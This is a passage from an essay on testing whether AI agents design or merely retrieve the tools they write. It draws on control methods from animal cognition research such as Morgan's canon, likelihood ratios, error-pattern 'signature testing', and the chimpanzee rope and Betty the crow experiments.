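# Testing whether AI agents invent and reuse tools: experimental controls from animal cognition

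## What tool-making is and why success alone does not prove it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on an environment such as a file system, a website or a game, sees the result, and acts again until it finishes or uses up its budget. Developers give most agents some tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Many agents now also write their own tools and keep them for later. *AllocBench* (2026), a test of how agents use a limited allowance of new tools, mentions scripts, macros (fixed sequences of steps), skills, and wrappers, which are small programs that make larger ones easier to use.

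An AI agent can arrive at a working tool in several ways. It may work out what the task needs and build the tool to fit, or it may reproduce a program from its training data, follow a hint in the instructions, or find a solution after many attempts. Success alone doesn't show which of these happened. Researchers on animal tool use have faced this difficulty for over a century. They address it with control conditions, which are versions of a test where the ability in question and a rival explanation predict different results.

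### Tools and the making of them

The most influential definition of animal tool use comes from *Animal Tool Behavior*, a catalogue by Benjamin Beck that he later revised with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup. Under this definition, given in full in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021), an animal uses a tool when it employs an object outside its body to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself more efficiently. The object must be loose, or attached but still movable. The animal must hold and directly manipulate it during or before use, and must be responsible for orienting it properly. A chimpanzee fishing for termites meets these conditions. It pushes a stick into the mound, waits for the insects to bite it, pulls it out and eats them (Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues, 2026, *Impacted Bones*).

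Critics find the definition too broad. Colbourne and colleagues sorted the book's catalogue into 201 kinds of tool use and found that only 81 met a narrower standard, "tooling", in which the animal grasps an object and uses it to control a mechanical contact with a target. Dropping stones into a tube to raise the water level does not meet that standard. Neither definition identifies the mental processes behind the behaviour. *Response*, written in a dispute over whether dogs that chew sticks are using tools, argues that "tool use" names a way of interacting with an object, and that quite different mental processes can produce it.

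In tool manufacture, the animal also changes an object so that it works as a tool, or works better as one. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Generation of Novel Ideas in Middle Childhood* lists four ways of doing this: detaching, subtracting, reshaping, and adding or combining. A chimpanzee does the first two when it breaks off a twig and strips the leaves.

A language model has no hand or beak, so the definition needs translation. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, describe each tool by a schema, which covers such things as its name, a description, the constraints on its use and the format of what it returns. They write one use of a tool as

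Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

Here the agent calls tool *d* with arguments *u* while the environment is in state *s*. It receives feedback *f*, such as a table or an error code, and the environment moves to state *s′*. Choosing the right arguments is roughly equivalent to orienting the stick in the chimpanzee's case.

For an agent, a tool is a function, script, server or written procedure that it can call or follow to act on a task. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns an output, and a script is a program file that the agent runs. A tool server is a running program that offers a set of functions to any agent that connects to it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) uses two systems to illustrate the two forms of stored skills. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from past work and places them in the agent's memory for it to follow, while Agent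 Skill Induction adds verified programs to the actions the agent can take. Tool-making means producing or modifying any of these tools, rather than using one that somebody supplied. The four actions of animal manufacture apply reasonably well to agents: an agent can extract a function from a larger program, delete what it does not need, change how it behaves, or join it to another.

### An ordinary episode, and three claims about it

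Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to total a year of invoices spread over forty spreadsheets. The agent opens a few and finds that they format amounts differently, so it writes a short script that reads a file and converts every amount to one format. The first run fails on two files that use commas as decimal marks. The agent edits the script and runs it again, and the total for March now matches the bookkeeper's hand calculation. The agent saves the script with a one-line description in its skill library, a folder of tools and notes that it keeps from one task to the next. A month later, the bookkeeper wants the same invoices broken down by supplier. The agent finds the description, loads the script, runs it, and groups the results.

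To show that the agent invents tools and benefits from them, we need evidence that it made the tool, that the tool was new to it, and that it reused the tool because the tool helped. The two answers could be correct even if any of these claims were false.

A log of the run usually shows who wrote the file. It may also show that the bookkeeper's instructions contained most of the code, in which case the agent adapted a supplied tool. The finished product is weaker evidence than the log. Capuchin monkeys that pound stones accidentally produce flakes that broadly resemble Oldowan tools, an early stone technology of human ancestors. Hurwitz and colleagues note that this undermines the assumption that early hominins must have made such flakes on purpose.

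Children can also make a tool before they can invent one. According to *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge*, they can make a working tool after a demonstration from about the age of three, but make one spontaneously only from about five. The finished tool, such as a bent hook, may look the same whether or not the child saw a demonstration. In the bookkeeper's case, the model may have learned from similar programs in its training data, since public code contains many that clean up spreadsheets. It could then have written this one with little attention to the invoices, and the file would look the same.

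A claim of reuse can be wrong in more ways. Zhang separates five levels for measuring a stored skill: whether the agent can see it, whether a search ranks it highly for the present task, whether the agent loads or runs it, whether the agent then follows it, and what outcome results. A better outcome does not imply that the middle three occurred, because the names and descriptions of skills in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour even when it never invokes any of them. An agent may also run a stored tool without gaining anything. *AllocBench* stresses that building a tool takes a fixed amount of work that only later uses can make up for, and the bookkeeper's agent might have written an equally good script afresh in a minute. Testing this would require giving the second task to the same agent without its library.

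### Retrieval, design and the meanings of "new"

A tool that seems new may come from retrieval or design. Retrieval means reproducing or lightly adapting a tool that the agent met in training or in the test materials. (Engineers also use the word for looking something up in a library, but here it has only the first sense.) Design means producing a tool by working out what the task requires, so that the tool changes when the requirements change.

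These are the ends of a range. Close to the retrieval end, a model writes out a familiar function with new column names. Further along, it makes substantial changes to a known program to suit a new purpose, or combines parts of several programs in a way it has not seen before. Human programmers do much of their work in this middle region, so working there is not a failing in an agent. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, take a similar view of stereotyped and flexible tool use in animals. They point out that animals with an inherited specialisation can use tools flexibly and that spontaneous inventions often draw on inherited predispositions, and they propose a spectrum instead of two kinds.

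The last part of the definition of design makes the range testable, because experimenters can change the requirements and see whether the tool changes with them. Auersperg, Köck and colleagues (2018), in *Tool making cockatoos adjust the lengths but not the widths*, tested this with Goffin's cockatoos, parrots that are not specialised tool users. The birds could cut strips from cardboard to get food that was out of reach in an apparatus. The experimenters varied either the distance to the food or the diameter of the opening the tool had to pass through. Some strips simply used the full length of the sheet, but the birds also adjusted length to distance. They did not adjust width to the opening, and a verdict of "design" or "no design" would have hidden this difference.

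In research on tool use, "new" can describe the problem or the solution. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023), in *Robot tool use*, report a classification of flexible tool use into old solutions for new problems, new solutions for old problems, and new solutions for new problems. "New" can also describe different aspects of the tool. Making a known tool from an unfamiliar material, modifying a known type for an unfamiliar purpose, and inventing a type that did not exist before all count as innovative in *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*.

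Whether a tool counts as new also depends on whom it is new to. In studies of children and animals, researchers normally mean new to the individual. *Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* defines innovation as independent problem solving without social learning or a model solution. By that standard, a child who bends her first hook innovates, even though people made fish hooks more than 16,000 years ago. For a language model, a tool can be new to the agent, with nothing like it in the agent's library or the material in front of it, yet be common in the model's training data. Only newness to the training data would rule out retrieval, and this is hard to establish because outsiders can seldom search that data.

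Newness to the world is easier to estimate. For each task, *When AI Designs AI* (2026) places machine-learning methods by humans and agents in an explicit space of design choices, which human experts review, and measures the distances between the methods. A large distance shows that an agent's method differs from the human ones in the comparison, but not how the agent arrived at it, since random variation can also produce unfamiliar methods. A short distance does not prove copying either, because an agent could work out from a task's requirements a tool that thousands of programmers have already derived.

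### How tests of tool creation came to measure success

The first well-known systems in which language models made reusable tools date from 2023. LATM ("large language models as tool makers") used a powerful model to write tools that a weaker one could call, which improved results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, according to *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026). CREATOR separated writing a general tool from deciding how to apply it to a given problem, and was tested mainly on mathematical and tabular questions. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting an object, kept those that worked in a skill library, and reused them in harder tasks. More recent work trains models directly to make tools or, like *Tool-Genesis* (2026), aims to test tool creation in its own right.

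The early developers mostly reported how many questions the system answered correctly or how far it got in the game. Known answers and visible progress let a program do the scoring, and a single number allowed comparison with a system that makes no tools. A higher score was also the right evidence for their purpose, since they wanted to build something that performed better, not to establish where the tools came from. *Joint Optimization* observes that these systems treated tool writing as a matter of prompting and left the quality of the tools to emerge as a by-product. Its own method runs each generated tool on up to 16 held-out questions, which at least separates a tool that works in general from one that fits a single case.

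Evaluations still tend to score the end result, even though those aims no longer apply. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of whether agents discover tools unprompted, criticizes standard benchmarks for recording only whether the agent succeeded and whether it made a tool. Many benchmarks also require the agent to make a tool, so they cannot show whether it would have made one unprompted.

### Comparative cognition and its two errors

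Comparative cognition is the study of how different animals take in, process, store and act on information. Its researchers want to explain how an animal does something clever, as well as show that it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the field's central procedure as eliminating alternative explanations. On one account it discusses, a hypothesis gains more support when researchers eliminate more rivals and when those rivals were more plausible. For example, crows that drop nuts on a road and collect the cracked pieces may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may be following a habit of dropping nuts from a height that is older than cars. A first step in distinguishing these explanations is to check whether approaching cars affect when the birds drop their nuts.

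Researchers studying animal tool use can credit an animal with too much. A recent publication reported that puffins scratch themselves with sticks and drew large conclusions about the evolution of tool use in birds. According to Colbourne and colleagues, the evidence was one sighting from far away and an eleven-second video in which the stick touches the bird for less than a second. The bird may have been trying to scratch itself with its beak, or shaking its head.

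The opposite error is to credit a subject with too little ability, and tests that suit humans make it more likely. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example from research on dogs. Early experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container to a place the dog could not see, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs searched badly, and the experimenters concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tasks now suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

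Voudouris and colleagues argue that AI research risks both underestimating and overestimating what systems can do, and should borrow the methods that animal psychologists developed to avoid these errors. As an example of underestimation, they cite language models' mistakes in sums with large numbers. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and the usual way of splitting long numbers obscured the place value of each digit. Splitting them from right to left greatly improved the results. As an example of overestimation, they compare Clever Hans, the horse whose apparent arithmetic depended on cues from people, with image classifiers that rivalled humans at naming objects but failed on pictures with imperceptible changes.

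The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related case in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and in the essay based on it, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Mitchell asks evaluators to distrust their tendency to see human traits in machines, design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour, vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind a score, distinguish what a system can do from what a particular test lets it show, and study failures. In Mitchell's view, control experiments are perhaps the most important of these, and AI researchers largely ignore them.

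Mitchell uses a dispute about infants as a model for how this kind of testing should work. In 2007, researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred the puppet that helped it to the one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they changed which scenes included the bounce, the babies preferred the puppet from the scenes that had it. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that changes in the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

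Mitchell's group has applied the same suspicion to AI. They gave simple visual puzzles to three models, including OpenAI's o3, and to a group of people. Each solver had to infer a rule from examples, apply it to a new grid, and state the rule. When their answers were correct, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules concerned incidental details of presentation, such as the numbers that stood for colours. The models are from 2025, so the percentages will be out of date, but the same method can be used to test a script that gives the right total, by asking what rule the script follows and whether it is the rule the task required.

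AI agents are harder to test than animals in one way and easier in another. An experimenter can raise a crow away from tool-using adults and see whether it still picks up a stick. Doing the equivalent with a large language model would mean retraining it without the relevant code, which would be very expensive. But an experimenter can start an agent on the same task a hundred times from the same point, with or without its library, while a crow cannot be returned to the moment before it solved a problem.

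## Morgan's canon and the choice between retrieval and design

A hundred runs of one task show how often an agent succeeds, but every success still has more than one possible explanation. Animal psychologists choose between such explanations using a rule called Morgan's canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) that researchers should never credit an animal's behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it.

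Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate. Morgan had watched Tony's many earlier attempts, and trial and error was enough to explain how the dog learned to do it. A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that Tony understood how the gate worked.

Some readers took the canon as a ban on higher explanations. Morgan replied in the second edition, in 1903, that it doesn't exclude a higher process if there is already independent evidence that the animal has it. Karin-D’Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan’s Canon in Comparative Psychology*, complains that textbooks usually print only a fragment of the original statement, and that this has encouraged the misreading.

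The qualification matters for AI agents. If a model has solved a problem that nobody had solved before, observers have independent evidence that it can design something. They may then consider design as an explanation for its next tool, but the model may still have retrieved that tool, just as an inventive programmer may copy a date-conversion function from an old project.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth calls explanations that appeal to lower processes "killjoy explanations". A crow that seems to solve a problem by insight may be drawing on its natural repertoire or following cues in front of it. A chimpanzee that seems to know what another sees may be using learned and inherited rules about what to expect in social situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shettleworth also argues that simple and unconscious processes account for more of human behaviour than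 we tend to assume. When an AI agent writes a script, the usual killjoy explanation is that the model's training data contained a similar one.

### Objections to the canon

Critics complain that "higher" and "lower" have no agreed meaning. Psychologists have used the contrast to separate concepts from sensations, conscious thought from automatic responses, and other kinds of learning from associative learning, in which an animal links one event with another or an action with its result. These divisions don't coincide. The last division has also blurred, because modern models of associative learning can reproduce behaviour that psychologists once treated as clearly cognitive.

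Morgan did not base his canon on simplicity, though many people read it as a preference for simple explanations. He wrote that "surely the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth." The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that simplicity counts in favour of a hypothesis only when background assumptions about the particular problem connect simplicity with truth. Without them, simplicity can be used to support competing hypotheses. The primatologist Frans de Waal, for example, argued that if chimpanzees behave as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are at work, since otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour by two routes. A sceptic can argue that it is simpler to explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without the human process.

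Simon Fitzpatrick, also a philosopher, would drop the canon and let researchers weigh whatever evidence they have. On this view, a result that fits both a higher and a lower process gives no reason to choose the lower one, and the researcher should suspend judgement. Such a result would not justify claiming either that an agent designed its tool or that it remembered it.

Sceptics can also set the standard for the higher process too high. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the combined error of defining an ability by what humans can do and exaggerating what humans usually do. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Some sceptics accept only an abstract form of it that works across very different situations, yet concede that adults seldom use this form in everyday life. Similarly, some researchers require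 an animal to replay its past consciously before crediting it with memory for events, although human memory is largely reconstructed and often false.

Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that when people and animals share a mental operation, we should explain it by the same hypothesis in both. We should therefore apply the same scepticism to the person as to the animal. A reviewer who dismisses an agent's script because public code contains similar ones should judge a human programmer's script by the same standard.

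### The best case for keeping it

The strongest defence of the canon treats it as a claim about what is common in nature. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, and the encyclopedia's account of their work, Morgan justified the rule on the grounds that higher faculties develop out of lower ones through evolution, so fewer species should have them. The philosopher Adrian Currie defends a similar version that favours traits that are ancient or evolve easily. Before seeing data on a species, a researcher should therefore expect the more widespread process.

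This reading makes sense of Morgan's qualification. The rarity of a higher process across species is a reason for caution only while we know little about the animal being tested, and it hardly matters once other tests show that the animal has that process.

The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out a risk of circularity. If researchers record every ambiguous result as associative learning, associative learning will look more common than it is, and its apparent frequency will justify recording the next ambiguous result the same way.

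Whatever its logic, the canon is also useful in practice because it counters people's readiness to attribute minds. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost all the viewers described the shapes in human terms, such as chasing or fighting. An observer who must first address a duller explanation needs a control condition for it. Buckner criticises sceptics, but he credits the canon with this effect on experimental design.

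### Whether recall is the simpler explanation

The evolutionary defence doesn't transfer to language models, because they have no family tree in which recall came before design. The nearest substitute would be a survey of cases in which researchers know how a model produced its tools. If most were recalled, recall would be the better first guess about the next tool. Mikhalevich's warning applies here too, because researchers who counted every tool resembling public code as recalled would overestimate how common recall is.

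Without such a survey, the case for recall tends to rest on the fact that it seems simpler. Whether it is depends on what we count. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts a model that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition. A table covering every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, while the method taught in schools needs a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. Recall is therefore much more complex if we count stored items, but simpler if we count the kinds of process we credit to the model, since everyone agrees that language models memorise some of their training text.

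The same ambiguity affects the bookkeeper's invoice script from the previous section. If the model recalled the script, it must have stored a suitable one, or several partial ones, and found what it needed in an enormous collection. If it designed the script, it must know a programming language and the ways people write amounts of money, and must have applied that knowledge to the files it opened. It isn't obvious which account is simpler. Recall may seem simpler only because search engines and copied homework have made it familiar.

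Recall is still a serious possibility when a task is familiar. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell points out that exams written for people make assumptions that fail for systems able to memorise and approximately retrieve so much. Recall is therefore one of the explanations to test, but it should not be the default conclusion when a test is inconclusive.

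A single network may also contain both mechanisms. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised particular sums and later formed a circuit that carried out a general method, but the memorised answers kept interfering with their performance on new sums until a further phase of training removed them. During that period the networks had both memorised sums and learned addition, so it is more useful to ask which mechanism produced a given result than which one the network had.

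### Comparing what the explanations predict

Researchers can do without the canon if they list the rival explanations before the test and then look for a case where the predictions differ. Karin-D'Arcy gives the example of a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned script for traffic lights, or may have learned that waiting brings honking from behind. All three explanations predict the same behavior at a busy junction, but a driver who moves only to avoid honking should be slower to move at an empty junction at night.

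A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the agent designed the tool) ÷ P(observation if it retrieved the tool)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation doesn't help to choose. For example, an agent might do the invoice task twice, first with the original files, which have headings such as "amount" and "supplier", and then with relabelled files. In the relabelled files, arbitrary strings replace the headings, so the agent has to work out from the contents which column lists the amounts. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

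| Observation | Probability under design | Probability under retrieval | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the original files | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Success on the relabelled files | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Failure on the relabelled files | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. If design and retrieval seem equally likely at first, the odds of design are 1 to 1. Success on the original files leaves them unchanged, however impressive the script looks. Success on the relabelled files raises them to 4 to 1, an 80% probability of design, while failure on those files would lower them to 1 to 4, or 20%.

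A follower of Morgan might start with odds of 1 to 4 for design over retrieval. The same success on the relabelled test would multiply those odds by four and make them even. On its best reading, the canon is therefore a view about the starting odds, and two people can disagree about those while agreeing that success on the test multiplies them by four.

The ratio can't be multiplied for every repeat of the same test. If a model recognises a common invoice layout despite the strange headings, it will probably do so on every run, so ten successes on one file give little more evidence than one. Testing ten different relabelled problems gives better evidence. The ratio also compares only two explanations. If the experimenter has left a comment in the files that explains the columns, an agent following it might also succeed with probability 0.8, and the test can't distinguish design from hint-following.

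The hardest part is defending an interpretation of the scores, as a dispute recounted by Millière and Rathkopf shows. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on analogy puzzles in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

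The two sides disagreed about how likely a model with the ability was to fail. The invoice example is open to the same objection. If the strange headings also made the files harder to read, a designing agent might succeed with a probability of only 0.3. The ratio would then fall from 4 to 1.5, and success would be weak evidence of design. Testing people, or an agent given the column meanings, on the relabelled task would help show how much difficulty the relabelling itself adds.

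### Patterns of error

A pass rate leaves out much of what an experiment reveals. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call the usual approach "success testing" and propose "signature testing" instead. A signature is any pattern in a subject's errors, limits or biases that narrows down, slightly or substantially, the processes that could explain its behavior. An explanation then has to account for the mistakes as well as the successes.

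Vonk (2020), in *Twenty Years after Folk Physics for Apes*, welcomes the move away from success testing but finds the field has been slow to make it. She also wants researchers to stop sorting results into "positive" and "negative", because many competing factors can produce either kind of result.

A rope experiment shows what a signature can add. Povinelli and Henley (2020), in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to Strong Inferences*, tested seven adult chimpanzees that had used tools in studies for most of their lives. Each ape had to pull in a block carrying food. On some trials, a closed loop of rope ran around a peg on the block, and the ape could pull the block in by one side of the loop. On others, the rope was untied, with both ends in reach. Pulling only one end usually dragged the other away and left the block behind, so the ape had to hold both.

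The apes got the food on every loop trial. With the untied rope, two of the seven succeeded on the first trial and one on the second. The group then improved quickly and stayed at 75% success or better. Success rates alone would suggest that most of the apes had mastered a tricky problem in a few attempts.

Their opening moves are more informative. As the apes learned to grasp both ends of the untied rope, most of them also began to grasp both sides of the loop, where they didn't need to. By the end, six of the apes were grasping both lengths first, on both kinds of rope, in about 80% of sessions. A general routine of grasping everything and pulling explains this better than a judgement about which rope was connected. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the loop sometimes slid round the peg before the block moved, so using two hands also saved effort.

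The seventh ape, Megan, was one of the two weakest performers on the untied rope. Megan never grasped both sides of the loop, but began half of the untied trials by grasping both ends. In the trial-by-trial records, Megan is the only ape that used the two-handed grip more often on the untied rope, which required it, than on the loop. One ape and six trials can't support a conclusion about understanding, but a ranking by pass rate would not have shown this difference.

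A language model's errors can also indicate how it solves a task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked models to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, so a system that followed it would do equally well on all messages of the same length. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

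In 2024 the same group repeated the work with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but was still more accurate when the answer was common text. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect needs to be measured again in current ones. The method can still be used on stronger models because it examines which items a model gets wrong, not only how many.

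If a model's errors depend on how common the text is, that is evidence that it relies on its training text, but it doesn't prove that the model only retrieves. A model could carry out the cipher correctly in most places, make a slip, and then drift towards a familiar sentence. Similarly, people who can read still find common words easier to read than rare ones.

In a test of tool-making, the experimenter can contrast how common a pattern is in public code with whether the agent sees it in the task. Suppose some of the bookkeeper's files use the usual Indian format for one hundred thousand, 1,00,000, and the agent opens one of them before writing its script. If the agent retrieves a standard script, its errors should cluster on formats that are rare in public code, even those it saw in the files. If it designs the script from the files, its errors should cluster on formats it never saw there.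 Two agents could each convert 90% of the amounts correctly but make their errors on entirely different amounts.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal workings can also look for the mechanism behind its behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining this with behavioural experiments. In the work on modular addition, inspection showed that the general circuit existed before the network's answers on new sums reflected it, an ability that a pass rate would have missed. Zhong and colleagues later found that even fully trained networks can run several methods for the same task at once, some more general than others.

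Inspection can therefore show that a model contains a general method. The model may also have memorised the answer, so more work is needed to show that the method produced a particular output. Researchers usually alter the suspected mechanism and check whether the output changes as expected.

Salay (2022), in *Accepting the Povinelli-Henley Challenge*, gives a reason to be careful at this step. She imagines a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate chain of levers and ramps, in which a ball rolls over a lever and sets off the rest. An observer can tell from the lever's position that a ball has passed, but the machine doesn't use that information, since the lever only flips the next switch. Similarly, a researcher may find activity inside a model that rises whenever a file uses commas as decimal marks. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the activity to choose how its script should read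 numbers.

Scale is another limit, because a network trained on a single kind of sum is tiny compared with an agent that reads forty files and writes a program. Access is limited too, since outside researchers usually can't inspect commercial models. Researchers may also be tempted to mark a model down because its method differs from ours, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". They argue that a model is competent at addition if its method works generally, even if the algorithm is unfamiliar.

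### Whether more tests can ever settle the matter

Povinelli and Henley argue, based on their rope experiments, that no result in this kind of test, not even perfect performance from the first trial, could give strong evidence that an animal reasons about causes in the abstract.

Povinelli and Henley distinguish two ways an animal may represent a situation. It may keep track of relations it can perceive, such as that the block stays put when it pulls one length of rope and moves when it pulls both. It may also have an abstract concept, such as the transfer of force, that covers ropes, hooks and colliding balls alike. An animal that reasons about force must still perceive the ropes and blocks, which it could do without any concept of force. Povinelli and Henley then argue that the perceived relations are always enough to produce the successful action, which would mean that success never requires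 the abstract concept.

Changing the task doesn't help, in their view. A new version has to resemble the animal's past experience closely enough to make sense to it, yet differ enough that the animal can't solve it from that experience alone. Nobody has a principle for finding that point, and their own apes had nearly twenty years' experience with ropes, sticks, sacks and chains. Fast learning isn't decisive either, because no theory predicts how quickly an animal without the abstract concept should learn. Even the number of trials is doubtful, since an ape that watches a rope end slide away, sees it leave the peg and then sees the window close may have had several lessons in what the experimenter records as one trial.

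A reviewer of Povinelli and Henley's paper suggested a harder case, a well-known experiment in which orangutans got a peanut out of a tube by spitting water into it until the nut floated up. Povinelli and Henley point out that the experimenters had made the tube too narrow for fingers, and imagine a version in which the experimenters also fixed the tube in place and took away every stick. Spitting was one of the few things left to try, and the orangutans took nine minutes on average to try it. An ape may simply spit because it wants to touch the nut with something, then spit again when it sees the nut rise.

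Defenders of animal reasoning reply that these explanations are ad hoc, since the sceptic can produce a new one after each result. Povinelli and Henley answer that theirs is a single claim that applies in advance to every experiment of this type. That answers the objection, but an explanation that allows every outcome can't make each of them likely, because the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. A rival that predicted one particular outcome would gain support if that outcome occurred, even though the sceptic's explanation also allows it. Povinelli and Henley show that success doesn't require abstract reasoning, but a likelihood ratio measures whether abstract reasoning makes success more probable.

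They can reasonably respond that calculating the ratio requires an estimate of how likely first-trial success is for an ape that has handled ropes for twenty years but has no concept of force, and nobody can currently give one. This seems to me the part of the argument that holds up, and it is a serious problem for much of the animal literature.

 It leaves the ratio unknown, however, which is different from showing that it equals 1.

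Two other replies are weaker. Some defenders say that one abstract concept is more economical than a long list of separate rules, while Povinelli and Henley say that perception alone is more economical than perception plus a concept. As with the table of sums, the two sides are counting different things, so economy can't decide between them. Others say that abstract reasoning has become more plausible as studies accumulate, but Povinelli and Henley are right that this is circular if every study has the same flaw.

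Salay accepts their conclusion about tool-use experiments but finds a double standard in their proposal to study how abstract reasoning affects adult human behaviour and use the results as a benchmark. People, too, could have learned to handle ropes and hooks without consulting an internal concept of force. Salay suggests that simple processes supported by language and other social practices may produce much of what looks like abstract reasoning in humans. If so, no one has yet identified a subject that is known to reason abstractly and could be used to check that the test detects this ability.

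Povinelli and Henley say their position would change with independent evidence of what perception-based reasoning can't do, or of an effect that only abstract reasoning has. Their "never" applies to experiments that measure whether, or how quickly, an animal masters a physical problem, and they leave open whether other types of task could succeed.

Part of their argument carries over to AI agents. A relabelled task must still resemble something in the training data, or the model couldn't interpret it, and there is no agreed point at which the resemblance is too weak for retrieval to work. But claiming that an agent designed a tool is more modest than claiming that it has an abstract concept of cause. An experimenter can test the design claim by changing the requirements and observing whether the tool changes too.

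The missing probability is also easier to estimate for software than for apes. An experimenter can build a retrieval-only system from a search engine for public code and a program that renames variables, then run it on the relabelled invoices. Its pass rate would replace the invented 0.2 in the table. That rate would be a minimum estimate of how often a language model could pass by retrieval, because the model can also blend fragments of many remembered programs.

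## How animal researchers argue about flexible tool-making

A subject's chance of succeeding without inventing anything depends on what it could already do. The best-known case in research on animal tools is Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent wire into hooks in 2002. Textbooks presented this as an invention for more than a decade. Then field researchers found that wild crows of the same species also bend their tools, and the debate about Betty shifted to what counts as invention.

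### Betty and the wire

Betty lived in an aviary in Oxford with an older male, Abel. Both had grown up in the wild. Weir (2005), in *Cognitive psychology of tool use in New Caledonian crows (Corvus moneduloides)*, describes the apparatus as a clear vertical tube with a small bucket at the bottom. The bucket held a piece of pig heart, and the crows needed a tool to lift it out by its handle.

The first experiment tested whether the crows would choose the right tool. In each trial they had two pieces of garden wire, one straight and one already hooked. On the fifth trial Abel flew off with the hooked wire. Betty probed with the straight one for eight seconds, then pushed its tip into the sticky tape at the base of the tube and pulled the other end around. This bent the wire only slightly, and the bucket stayed where it was. She moved to the edge of the tray, wedged the wire into the tape there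 and pulled again. The wire was now bent 65 degrees, and she used it to lift out the bucket.

The next day Weir supplied only straight wire. If the earlier bends had been accidents of handling, new ones should have been rare. In 17 trials Betty bent the wire ten times and got the food with it eight times. She dropped one of the other two bent wires into the tube, and Abel took the other and used it himself. Each bird lifted the bucket with straight wire only once over the two days.

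There were good reasons to call this an invention. The few people who had watched wild New Caledonian crows make hooks had seen them carve them from the joint of a forked twig, without bending anything. Betty's only known experience of pliable material since her capture was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. The bending also looked deliberate, because she spent minutes at a time poking wires into holes around the aviary without bending them much, and she poked the hooked wire into the tape five times without pulling it sideways.

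Weir was more cautious about the crow Betty's tool-making than the textbooks. Betty once bent a straight wire while a hooked one was available, and when she had a choice, she picked up the hook first on only 7 of 13 trials. By the second day she had also used ready-made hooks several times, so she already knew the kind of tool she later made.

In a follow-up, Weir and Alex Kacelnik tested whether Betty was repeating a movement that had happened to work. They gave her aluminium strips, which called for a different technique, and over several trials she developed new ways to bend them. When the task needed a straight tool and the strips came bent into a U, she unbent them on four of five trials. But she sometimes tried a strip before shaping it, and sometimes used the wrong end afterwards. Weir concluded in a thesis that it was unclear whether she fully understood the task.

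### What the wild crows showed

For *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015) caught 18 wild crows and kept them briefly in field aviaries. They gave the birds forked stems from a shrub that local crows like to use, and logs with food in drilled holes. The crows made 85 hooked tools. Ten of the birds also bent the shafts of some or all of their tools.

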